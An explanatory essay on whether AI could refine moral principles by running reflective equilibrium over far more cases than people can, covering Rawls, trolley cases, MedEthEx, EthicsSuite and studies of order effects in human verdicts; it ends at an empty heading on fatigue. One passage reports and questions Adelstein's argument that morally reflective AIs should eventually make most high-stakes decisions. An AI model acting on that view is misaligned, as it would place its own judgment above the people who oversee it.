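# Can AI improve moral principles by testing them on far more cases than people can?

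## Reflective equilibrium and the use of cases

Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's moral principles and judgments agree, after the person has revised each in light of the other. The term also refers to the method of seeking that state. It comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), though Rawls noted that Nelson Goodman had already described something similar for the rules of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers often use it without naming it. Anyone who proposes a principle, tests it on examples and then adjusts one or the other is probably using it. Much of the work is in the examples, and some people would give that part to AI, which could get through far more of them.

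### Judgments and principles

The method starts from what a person already believes, but Rawls admits only considered judgments, which are moral judgments made with adequate information, in good conditions and without a stake in the answer. He excludes judgments that people make while frightened or upset, or with little confidence. In *Methodology*, the bioethicists David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum give the example of a man in the middle of an affair who concludes that adultery is not wrong. He may be right, but his stake in the answer makes his opinion poor evidence.

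These conditions restrict how someone reaches a judgment but not its content, so a calm, informed and disinterested person can meet them and still hold a monstrous view. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise this objection using the example of someone who believes, on due consideration, that morality requires killing at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the method admit such judgments anyway, because excluding them in advance would require the moral criteria that the method is meant to find.

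Some considered judgments are firmer than others. Rawls was confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and he treated such convictions as "provisional fixed points" that any acceptable theory must fit. He thought people were much less sure about the right distribution of wealth, where a principle that fits their firm convictions can offer guidance. When a principle and a judgment conflict, people may revise either one, even if the judgment is a fixed point. Rawls describes going back and forth, sometimes changing the theory and sometimes withdrawing a judgment, until the two coincide. The result is an equilibrium because principles and judgments agree, and it is reflective because people know which principles their judgments follow and where those principles come from. It may not last, because a single new case can upset it.

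Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium differ in how much a person must consider. In the narrow version, a person looks for principles that match the judgments they already hold and smooths out a few irregularities, which produces a tidy description of existing opinion. In the wide version, the one Rawls cared about, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from philosophy and the sciences. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a psychological theory of how wording sways people, which might lower one's confidence in a particular judgment. A person who seeks wide equilibrium may end up with a quite different morality.

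Rawls's ideal of wide reflective equilibrium requires considering "all possible descriptions to which one might plausibly conform one's judgments", along with every relevant philosophical argument. He thought "it is doubtful whether one can ever reach this state", because nobody can examine all the descriptions and it is questionable whether the idea of "all" of them is well defined. More labour might ease the first difficulty but not the second. Rawls settled for comparing his theory with a few familiar rivals.

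Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium after Rawls, thought background theories with independent support could reveal when a principle fits someone's judgments only by luck, as a false scientific generalization can fit the observations so far. Michael DePaul suggested the simpler remedy of looking at enough cases.

### What a case can do

A case is a described situation, real or imagined, on which someone can give a moral verdict by judging an act in it permissible, required or wrong. Case-testing means comparing a principle's implications about cases with people's verdicts on them. If the two agree, the case supports the principle, and the support is stronger when the case is unfamiliar and played no part in framing the principle. If they conflict, the case is a counterexample. If the principle implies nothing about the case, philosophers call the principle silent.

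A vague or narrow principle can look better than it is, because it rarely implies anything definite and so rarely meets a counterexample. DeGrazia and Millum therefore warn against rejecting a more precise theory merely because counterexamples to it are easier to find. Rawls was also wary of counterexamples. He assumed that every moral theory is mistaken somewhere, so one more counterexample may only confirm what everybody already knew. He wanted to learn how often and how badly a theory goes wrong compared with its rivals.

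The best-known cases in this literature are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. Philippa Foot began the discussion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) gave three of the cases their standard form.

- **Switch.** A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one workman instead.
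- **Footbridge.** The trolley is again heading for five. The only way to stop it is to push a very heavy man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him.
- **Transplant.** A surgeon has five dying patients: two need a lung, two a kidney and one a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up. He declines to give up his organs, and the surgeon could take them by force.

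(Thomson called the first two cases Bystander at the Switch and Fat Man. The shorter names appear in Joshua Greene's *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"*.) According to Greene, most people answer that the bystander may throw the switch. Everyone to whom Thomson put the other two cases said that pushing the man and cutting up the patient would be wrong. Yet in all three cases, one person dies and five live if the agent acts.

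### One round of revision

One candidate principle is that it is permissible to harm one person to prevent the same harm to several. It implies that the bystander may throw the switch, which agrees with the usual verdict. But it also implies that one may push the man and that the surgeon may operate, which the usual verdicts reject. The principle therefore has one case in support and two counterexamples, so we have to revise either the principle or the two verdicts that conflict with it.

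Suppose we revise the principle. The easiest repair would be to add "except by pushing people off bridges or taking their organs". DeGrazia and Millum call this kind of repair ad hoc, because it disposes of the awkward cases and yields almost no new implications to test. A better repair names a feature that the awkward cases share. One candidate, adapted from Kant, is that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Thomson gives a workable way to test this by asking whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just beforehand. The bystander could, but the surgeon and the agent on the footbridge could not, so the amended principle fits all three verdicts.

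Thomson then adds a case in which the side track loops back to the main one, so that the trolley would come round and hit the five if the one workman's body did not stop it. The bystander now needs the workman in order to save the five, so the amended principle forbids throwing the switch. Thomson thinks the bystander may still throw it, because she cannot believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference. If she is right, the principle fails this case after fitting the first three.

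Her own proposal has two conditions. One may harm the one to save the five only if one does it by turning onto him something that already threatens them, and only if the means of doing so do not themselves infringe his rights. Transplant fails the first condition, since organ failure threatens the five and the surgeon does not redirect it at the young man. Footbridge meets the first, perhaps surprisingly: the trolley that threatened the five now threatens the heavy man. It fails the second, because toppling someone off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. Switch and the loop case pass both. (The word "only" matters here. Without it the principle would be silent on Transplant and Footbridge, where its job is to forbid.)

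The proposal also has implications for less similar cases. Suppose a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and the machinery that would hold it up will release lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. Thomson judges that one may not start the machinery, and her principle gives the same result because the fumes are a new threat. If fumes are already drifting towards the five, both her judgment and the principle allow deflecting them towards the one. But suppose the bystander in the trolley case can reach the switch only by crossing the lone workman's land without permission. The principle forbids this because it infringes one of his rights, yet people Thomson consulted thought it clear that the bystander may go ahead. She accepts their verdict and suggests that the principle should count only infringements of particularly stringent rights. This further amendment raises the question of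 which rights are stringent. Thomson also admits that she does not find it clear why redirecting a threat should be specially exempt.

The other response is to keep the original principle and reject the verdicts that conflict with it, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Peter Singer offers a reason for doing so with Footbridge. He argues that people recoil from the push but stay calm about the switch because killing at close quarters was possible throughout human evolution and killing by diverting a vehicle was not. He sees no moral importance in how old a way of killing is. The argument gives some reason to distrust the Footbridge verdict, but the principle also permits the surgeon to operate. It is less obvious that Singer's explanation helps there, because although cutting a person open is an ancient way to kill, transplanting organs is a recent practice. Singer thought his argument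 counted against reflective equilibrium itself. Defenders of the wide version reply that it is exactly the kind of background theory they want people to consider.

A principle can also lead someone to give up a verdict. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson decided that the bystander in Switch must not act after all. Tanja Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, reconstructs the argument as a series of alternating adjustments to principles and verdicts. It starts with the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing one, which explains the verdict on Footbridge but conflicts with the verdict on Switch. Dropping the principle would leave most of the other verdicts without support, but it would be arbitrary to drop the Switch verdict at once, since nearly everyone seems to share it and nothing yet outweighs it.

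So Thomson looks for more cases. In the first, the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. Surely he must not kill the workman to save the five when he could save them by giving up his own life. In the second, he lacks that option but would not have taken it anyway. Thomson concludes that he may not impose on someone else a sacrifice he would refuse to make. In the third, he also lacks the option but would gladly have taken it. She argues that he still may not turn the trolley, because nobody is obliged to give up his life for five others, and so he cannot demand it of the workman. If neither the selfish bystander nor the generous one may throw the switch, it is hard to see who may, and Thomson gives up the original verdict that a bystander may do so.

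Rechnitzer thinks the reversal is defensible but denies that Thomson reached equilibrium. Thomson develops no rival position, draws on no background theory, and relies heavily on a disputed distinction between killing and letting die. Some of her new verdicts are also open to challenge. Frances Kamm objects that a state may sometimes draft soldiers even when the people drafting them would not volunteer. Thomson gave opposite verdicts on the same case in 1985 and 2008, largely because of the other cases she compared it with. Rechnitzer concludes that, in practice, much depends on whether people come up with the right scenarios.

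### The round as a program

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from an enormous quantity of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. It answers a question by producing a continuation bit by bit. The text that a user gives it is the prompt. The context is everything the model has before it when it answers, including any earlier cases and its own earlier answers. With such a model, a programmer could run the round just described as a loop:

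1. Propose a principle, such as the one about harming one to spare several.
2. Generate cases to which it might apply.
3. Obtain a verdict on each case.
4. Work out what the principle implies about each case, and list the conflicts.
5. Revise the principle, or withdraw a verdict.
6. Repeat until neither needs changing.

Most of the difficulty is in steps 3 and 5. In step 3, the verdicts might come from people or from the model. If the model produces them with the principle in its context, it may simply apply the principle, and no conflict will appear. Alice Baderin similarly complains that philosophers' verdicts are seldom independent of their theories, and she recommends using the public's verdicts instead. For step 5, the programmer has to supply a rule for deciding whether to revise the principle or the verdict when they conflict.

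Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote down one such rule and ran it as a computer simulation, using formal sentences in place of moral prose. The simulation alternates between revising a theory and revising a set of commitments. Each revision depends on how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the commitments remain to the initial ones. The process always stops in this model, according to the summary among DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects*, although full equilibrium is a more demanding condition than stopping. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated whole communities in which every member was sure to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard to get them to settle on a small number of equilibria. Two runs of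 the loop that begin with different verdicts might well stop at different principles, each of them consistent.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) uses reflective equilibrium to describe the state a model could reach by repeatedly adjusting its answers to fit one another, and links this process to greater accuracy and truthfulness. But measuring accuracy requires known correct answers, and nobody has one for Footbridge. *Reflect* (2026) describes a program in which a model answers a question, checks the answer against written principles, criticizes it and rewrites it. This is only half of the loop, because the program never revises the principles. Even the whole loop, as listed, handles only principles and verdicts. To seek wide equilibrium, a programmer would also have to include arguments and background theories,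 and let the program overturn principles or verdicts on the basis of them.

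## The argument that machines can test principles on more cases

A program that runs this loop could get through far more cases than a person, and the hope is that it would arrive at better principles as a result. Several people have defended parts of this argument, often on the way to some other conclusion. Put together, the parts make five premises:

1. When people test a principle on cases, they get through few of them, and fatigue, the order of the cases and lapses of attention affect their verdicts.
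2. Machines lack these limits.
3. A principle has better support if it fits more cases.
4. The cases in the test represent the cases that matter.
5. The verdicts on those cases are accurate enough.

The conclusion is that machines can give moral principles better support than people can.

The argument's last two premises are easy to overlook because many kinds of testing satisfy them easily, but they are harder to satisfy in ethics. Suppose a programmer tests a sorting routine on a million random lists of numbers. Checking whether each list came out in order is trivial, and random lists are probably a fair sample of the ones the routine will have to sort. A machine could test Thomson's trolley principle on 100,000 variants of Switch, changing the number of workmen, their ages and the layout of the track. Even if the principle fit every variant, we would still have little idea whether it works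 for a government deciding on a vaccine that will save thousands and kill a few. The verdicts used to test the principle could also be wrong. Thomson thought in 1985 that the bystander may throw the switch, and in 2008 that he may not. If she was right in 2008, a machine that gave her earlier verdict on all 100,000 variants would have been wrong about every one.

The argument also needs its first three premises. If people handled thousands of cases well, or if machines had the same failings as people, there would be no reason to prefer machines. And the extra cases must be useful, for instance by ruling out principles that fit a handful of cases by accident.

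None of the premises has to hold perfectly, because the argument concludes only that machines can test principles better than people do. Philosophers use small and rather odd sets of cases, so a machine might still do better even if its cases were lopsided and some of its verdicts were bad. But advocates have to show that the larger number of cases outweighs these flaws, and most have concentrated on the number.

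### Learning a principle from 18 cases

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson made part of this argument twenty years ago. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy that applied a simple form of utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. The user entered how much pleasure or displeasure each act would bring each person and how likely that was, and the program calculated the totals. The researchers thought an ideal version might follow the theory better than a person, since it would calculate strictly, stay impartial and consider every possible act. This is a clear statement of premise 2, although it concerns applying a principle rather than testing one. They still rejected the theory because it could permit killing one unimportant person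 to save five important ones, a problem that accurate calculation does not fix.

Their program MedEthEx instead worked from cases to a principle, using what the researchers say is essentially Rawls's method. It dealt with one kind of dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment that a doctor has recommended, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The researchers scored each option from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to prevent harm and to promote the patient's welfare.

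Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the patient decided freely and with understanding, and +1 if there is some doubt. It scores 0, −1 or −2 on harm, depending on how much harm the treatment would have prevented, and 0, −1 or −2 on lost benefit. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible profiles. The researchers supplied the right answer for four of them, and the program found a rule that also gave the right answer for the other 14. Under this rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or forfeit a great benefit. The doctor would therefore challenge seven of the 18 refusals and accept 11, including one by a patient who will probably die without an antibiotic but has long-standing religious objections to medicine.

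In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Anderson and Anderson say they believe nobody had stated this rule before, though it was implicit in what ethicists already agreed on. MedEthEx succeeded because it needed very few cases, so it does little to support the idea that a vast number would help. The right answers came from published work by two bioethicists and from the team's own ethicist, and the program could learn only where experts agreed. The researchers chose medicine partly because experts agree more often there than elsewhere. Restricting the cases this way makes premise 5 safer but somewhat weakens premise 4, because it excludes the disputed cases, on which people most want guidance. The Andersons accept the restriction. They think machines probably should not act where ethicists disagree, and they hope that describing a disagreement precisely will sometimes help to settle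 it.

### Claims that machines would judge better

The Andersons relied on experts, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, start from the ways expert judgment can fail. A transplant surgeon told them of being woken at three in the morning with a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Hospital ethics committees do better, but they also run short of time, and some members listen to certain colleagues more than to others. The public can be misinformed, forgetful, confused or biased. A properly programmed AI, by contrast, "will not forget or fail to attend to any information".

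Their remedy is to have an AI predict what people would decide without these failings. They would first ask people which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. Then they would present pairs of patients in which the accepted features favor different patients, and train a model on the choices. Finally, they would correct the model. To measure the effect of ignorance, they would vary how much information participants get and see how the answers change. To measure confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine features and look for features that gain weight only when the description gets long. They admit that such a change may be hard to tell from a reasonable response to context. The plan supports premises 1 and 2, and they take premise 5 more seriously than most. However, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not yet tried all of these corrections,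 and their goal was to predict verdicts, not to test moral principles.

Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, come closer to testing principles. They note that philosophers have limited memory and computing power for working out how one position bears on another, and they say an AI system would not be constrained in this way. They imagine tools that trace the consequences of a philosopher's view, including those that follow only when it is combined with other views, and that find counterexamples. Such tools would take over the loop's search for conflicts, but the philosopher would still decide whether a consequence is unacceptable.

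Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a bolder claim. His essay *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) observes that human intuitions often go wrong because of biases. People neglect the scale of a problem, for example, because they cannot picture it. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, presumably "wouldn't display biases of the standard sorts". The companion essay *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) argues that AIs that reflect on moral questions are more likely than people to answer them correctly, and should eventually make most high-stakes decisions.

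The argument relies heavily on the assumption behind the word "presumably." Adelstein also expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, such as the intuition that pointless pain is bad, and it is not obvious why the same training would pass on the good intuitions but not the neglect of scale. Adelstein does concede the more basic difficulty that reflection might only make beliefs more coherent, so that a reasoner with the wrong starting points stays wrong. In the five-premise argument, this is the possibility that premise 5 fails while the other four hold.

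Bentham's Bulldog reports a proposal from Carl Shulman that would supply some evidence about premise 5. Developers would build several superintelligences that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to verdicts on particular cases, and another to general principles. The developers would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics or forecasting, and then put the moral questions to that one. This would at least let them test the reasoning without already knowing the moral answers. But as Adelstein acknowledges, the best way to reason about mathematics may not be the best way to reason about Footbridge.

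### Attempts to automate the equilibrium

Some researchers have built systems. *Oops, Did I Just Say That?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced EthicsSuite, a collection of 20,000 moral situations for testing the suggestions that language models make. The researchers intended the situations to be complex and realistic. Their immediate problem was premise 5, because deciding whether a suggestion is unethical often takes an expert, and expert opinions on 20,000 situations would be very expensive. So they replaced that question with one a program can answer.

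The model suggests what to do, criticizes its suggestion, and then reconsiders it in light of the criticism. Equilibrium here is a fixed point, meaning that this procedure leaves the suggestion unchanged. If the model changes its suggestion, the test records an inconsistency.

The study, from May 2023, covered seven models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and counted 109,824 unethical suggestions. Ma and colleagues also used the procedure to repair suggestions as two of the models, ChatGPT and Llama-13B, produced them. These models are now old, so the count is little evidence about current ones. The study's definition of equilibrium is less dated, and it differs noticeably from Rawls's.

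For Rawls, someone who withdraws a verdict after hearing a good criticism has moved towards equilibrium. EthicsSuite counts the same change against the original suggestion. A model that recommended something cruel and raised no objection to it would pass, while one that gave way to every criticism would fail even when its first answer was right. The test also takes each situation separately, so it doesn't check whether a suggestion fits a principle or agrees with other verdicts. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Position*, a 2026 paper on moral consistency in language models, distinguish six kinds of consistency and argue that inconsistency can be justified in each. The figure of 109,824 therefore counts the suggestions that failed this test, but doesn't show how many were unethical.

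Betz and Richardson (2022) further trained a language model on a procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium, which made its beliefs more logically coherent and corrected its overall level of confidence. They traced part of the original incoherence to a known problem with majority opinion. Suppose one person thinks a treatment is safe and cheap, another thinks it is safe but expensive, and a third thinks it is cheap but dangerous. Each person is consistent, but a majority thinks the treatment is safe and a majority thinks it is cheap, while only one of the three thinks it is both. A model that learns from many people's writing can pick up such inconsistencies even if every writer was consistent.

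The most explicit attempt to automate moral reflective equilibrium is SACRE (Structurally Analyzed Collective Reflective Equilibrium), which *Doing Ethics with AI* (Ghose, Rasaee et al., 2026) presents as a way to choose a policy for a given situation. Peter Singer, one of the paper's co-authors, had earlier argued against reflective equilibrium. The procedure collects candidate policies from the public, experts and ethical theories. It scores how far each public candidate agrees with each expert one and ranks them by total score. It then adds the policies from ethical theories, scores again, and selects the policy with the highest total.

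The procedure selects the policy that agrees best with the other candidates, so the result depends on which policies are included. Adding several near-copies of one expert's proposal, for example, would help any public proposal that resembled it. As described, the procedure doesn't revise any of the candidates, and it handles one situation at a time. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* sketches something closer to Rawls's method, in which a model periodically revises its principles as new cases come in, or several models with rival moral outlooks argue with one another, but it describes these proposals as preliminary. EthicsSuite has thousands of cases, far more than MedEthEx's 18, but unlike MedEthEx it has no principle to test on them.

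### What "exhaustive" could mean

MedEthEx was exhaustive in one sense, because its rule covered every combination of the features on its list. This is harder for people to do with longer lists. Suppose 15 features matter in allocating a kidney, and each may favour patient A, patient B or neither. There are then 3¹⁵ combinations, or a little over 14 million. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that the number of comparisons grows exponentially with the number of features and soon becomes too large for any survey. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* raises a similar objection to systems like MedEthEx. A computer can at least generate all 14 million combinations and work out what a principle implies about each, so it has a large advantage over people if the argument is about exhaustiveness in this sense.

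Covering every *kind* of case is harder, because the list of duties may leave something out. The three duties in MedEthEx all concern the patient. If a man with infectious tuberculosis refuses treatment, freely and with full understanding, the rule requires the doctor to accept his decision, since nothing on the list represents the people he may infect. Going through the 18 profiles any number of times would not reveal the gap. Anderson and Anderson have a method for finding such gaps. If ethicists give different verdicts on two cases with the same profile, then either the list lacks a relevant feature or its scale is too coarse. But this works only if the ethicists read about the patients themselves, because the two cases look identical from the three scores alone. Asking for every kind of case in advance is also somewhat circular. To sort cases into morally different kinds, we would need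 to know which features matter morally, and that is a large part of what the testing was supposed to reveal.

The third and most demanding sense is every case that could arise. No list of these could be finished. Nobody had to decide who should get a kidney until surgeons could transplant one, and later inventions will bring dilemmas that no present collection contains. Rawls's doubt about "all possible descriptions" applies here, as does a problem that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises, of how to extend existing concepts to new situations. Neither 100,000 cases nor 100 million would be any particular fraction of the cases that could arise. Since the case set cannot be complete, anyone defending premise 4 for a general moral principle has to argue that the set is a good sample.

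### Where the verdicts come from

Testing a principle on cases requires a verdict on each one, and at this scale the verdicts can come from three sources. The fastest is the model itself, which can judge a case in seconds. Premise 5 then becomes a claim about the model's own moral judgment. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that leading models diverge on ethical dilemmas, and that prompting them to think in terms of moral rules makes them much more sceptical of arguments that the end justifies the means. A principle that permits pushing the man off the footbridge might therefore pass or fail depending on which model gives the verdict and what else is in its context.

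A model can instead predict the verdicts that people would give. This has the advantage that someone can check it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe training a model on 90% of the scenarios and seeing how well it predicts people's answers to the other 10%. But success would show only that the model knows what people think. If people are wrong about Switch, an excellent predictor will be wrong about it too, and about all its variants. Correcting the predictions for ignorance and bias might help, though checking them then becomes harder, because few people have ever answered under the ideal conditions. There is also a limit to what the extra verdicts can add. If a model learns from 10,000 human verdicts and then predicts a million more, the evidence about what people think still comes largely from the first 10,000. (A language model may know more about human opinion from its general training,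 but that too is a finite stock of what people have written.)

The remaining option is to collect the verdicts from people, which again limits the number of cases to what people can judge. At two minutes each, 100,000 cases would take one person about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, and fatigue would make the later verdicts hard to trust.

Dividing the work among many people makes it feasible. In a design roughly like one that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider, 1,000 participants each write 100 moral problems, for a total of 100,000, and then judge 100 written by other people. At two minutes a problem, the judging alone would take each participant over three hours. It would yield an average of only one outside verdict per problem, too few to distinguish a common opinion from an eccentric one. Ten verdicts per problem would take 33,000 hours in total. Even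 one verdict on each of the 14 million kidney comparisons would take nearly 480,000 hours.

Researchers can pay for some of those hours, but participants will still see their 100 cases in some order and read the ninetieth less carefully than the first. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest asking people only about the conflicts that reveal most about how they weigh the features. A machine could help pick out those conflicts, which is a more modest task than judging millions of cases by itself.

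## Order, fatigue and attention in human moral judgment

When people judge many cases in a row, their verdict on one can depend on which cases came before it. This is called an order effect, and it has the strongest evidence of the human failings in premise 1. The evidence for fatigue is weaker, although it includes a more famous study.

### Professional philosophers

Philosophers have taught and argued about trolley cases for years, so their judgments about them should be more consistent than most people's. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave pairs of cases in varying order to philosophers with graduate degrees, academics in other fields and people outside universities, who rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. One pair was a version of Switch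 and a version of Footbridge. Other pairs concerned moral luck (a drunk driver hits a tree, or a girl) and the difference between acting and failing to act.

Most people gave the two trolley cases the same rating, but the share depended on which they saw first. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives these percentages:

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
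| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The shift was largest among the ethicists, of whom the study had 91, though the differences between groups were within the range of chance.

At the end of the questionnaire, participants gave their opinion of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. It is the traditional explanation of why one may throw the switch but not push the man. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, and 46% if they had seen Footbridge first. When the order of the moral luck cases influenced opinion in the same direction, the gap widened to 70% against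 28%. Non-philosophers' opinions did not depend on the order, perhaps because many of them didn't connect the doctrine with the cases. The philosophers' result is more worrying for reflective equilibrium than the ratings are. Philosophers were fitting a principle to their verdicts, as the method recommends, so the arbitrary order of the cases affected whether they endorsed the principle.

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and one other case, in which the agent either pushes a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar or drops someone in front of it through a trapdoor. Half the participants were told to consider arguments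 on both sides and different ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other participants.

Switch was rated 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from the good side of the scale's midpoint of 4 to the bad side. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. Philosophers were about as susceptible to order as everyone else, and the study was large enough to detect even a small advantage for them. Reflection made no detectable difference to the size of the effect, and neither did familiarity with the cases (reported by 77% of the philosophers), a previously stable opinion (40%) or expertise on these questions (20%). The same participants also showed the well-known effect of wording on risky choices. Among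 philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when a problem described its outcomes as deaths, compared with 32% when it described the same outcomes as lives saved.

The earlier finding that order affects philosophers' endorsement of double effect did not replicate. 59% endorsed it when Switch came first and 62% when Switch came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that few participants had been in conditions close to the original ones, so the earlier finding may still be right, but only one study now supports it. The effect of order on verdicts is better supported, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) says that later work has confirmed it.

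Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds the results puzzling for a different reason. A philosopher who has taught Footbridge for years should remember her answer, whatever the order of the questions. Perhaps the people whose answers shifted had never settled on one, in which case their replies were not considered judgments and no careful philosopher would build a theory on them. Rini adds that only a minority shifted, at most 42% on double effect.

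The 42% figure is the difference between 70% and 28%, so it is a minimum. If the order moved some people in the opposite direction, more than 42% were affected. On the larger point, Schwitzgebel (2015) replies that philosophers who claimed stable opinions shifted as much as those who did not. Rini suspects that people dislike calling their professional opinions unstable, so the self-reports may be unreliable. But if so, philosophers can't easily tell which of their own judgments to trust, and following Rawls's advice to discard judgments held with little confidence will not remove the unreliable ones.

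### Why Footbridge changes Switch

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, had already presented several series of dilemmas in forward and reverse order. Order had an effect when all the dilemmas were of one kind, but no major effect in two more varied series. They concluded that such effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

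Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed those results and found that order affected judgments of some cases more than others. In one of the varied series, agreement with throwing the switch averaged 2.9 on a scale from −5 to +5 when Switch came first. It fell to 1.5 when Switch followed two medical cases in which saving five people means killing one healthy person. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello found the same asymmetry in 2008. In their study, 94% of people accepted throwing the switch when they judged it first and 78% when they judged it after Footbridge. Acceptance of the push in Footbridge stayed at 46% to 48% in either order.

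In their own experiment, Wiegmann and colleagues placed three intermediate cases between Switch and Footbridge, so that each case differed only a little from the one before. Fifty people took part, 25 in each order. Seventeen of those who began with Switch approved of throwing the switch, compared with eight of those who began with Footbridge and reached Switch last. The average rating of the push in Footbridge was 2.16 out of 6 in both groups.

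In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study, seeing Switch first also had a small effect on ratings of the push. Participants rated the push less bad after Switch (5.2) than before it (5.5). The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, less than a third of the push's effect on ratings of Switch.

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify prohibitions more than permissions. Someone who condemns the push may give a reason such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which then applies to Switch as well. Someone who approves of the switch may not have formed a reason to apply to the next case. Alternatively, the push may provoke an emotional reaction strong enough to override the influence of earlier cases and affect judgments of later ones.

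Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) instead explained order effects by how people picture the causes in each case. Nobody can save the five in Footbridge without killing the man. In Switch, the diverted trolley might stop before it hits anyone, so an earlier case can more easily influence how people understand the situation. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2025) tested the emotional explanation against this one, using dilemmas with little emotional force. Order effects still appeared, which favours the causal explanation. But when an object was sacrificed, the effect either vanished or became symmetrical, and no current theory accounts for that.

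Because of this asymmetry, shuffling the cases would not recover the verdict that people give on Switch alone. Some participants would still see Switch after Footbridge, and few would err in the opposite direction to balance them. Giving each person a single case avoids this problem. Wiegmann and colleagues did this in a pilot study with 100 students, and only three of the 20 who judged Switch disagreed with throwing the switch. This method requires more participants but doesn't require AI. But nobody compares any cases, and comparing them is most of what a person seeking reflective equilibrium does.

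### Legal and everyday cases

Courts also decide cases in sequence, and they often treat earlier decisions as precedents. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople. In the first study, participants acted as judges and decided whether to allow a hospital patient to kill himself on the premises so that surgeons could use his organs to save two other people. The patient had either multiple sclerosis or long-term depression.

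When the sclerosis application came first, 61 of 98 participants allowed it, but only 39 of 101 did when it followed the depression application. Most participants refused the depression application in either order.

The second study adapted a Victorian prosecution of shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy. In one version, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice. In the other, all three draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. Participants rated how reasonable it was for the survivors to plead that circumstances had forced them. The average rating for the killing of the apprentice was 51.5 out of 100 when that case came first and 36.2 when it followed the captain's. The second verdict had moved away from the first, the opposite of what one would expect if people merely wanted to look consistent. Most participants (61%) thought the first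 case had not influenced them.

Order effects can be much smaller in less dramatic cases. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018) used 64 everyday stories, including one about a man who puts a heavy box on a shelf above a colleague. The researchers changed the order of facts within each story and asked participants how severely to punish the agent, on a scale from 0 to 6. Agents who intended harm received an average of 3.86 when the intention came last and 3.74 when the outcome came last. That difference of 0.12 is too small to justify changing a moral theory. The study didn't vary the order of the stories themselves, so it doesn't show that order matters as little across a sequence of everyday cases, but it is a reason not to treat the trolley figures as typical.

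### Fatigue and the parole boards

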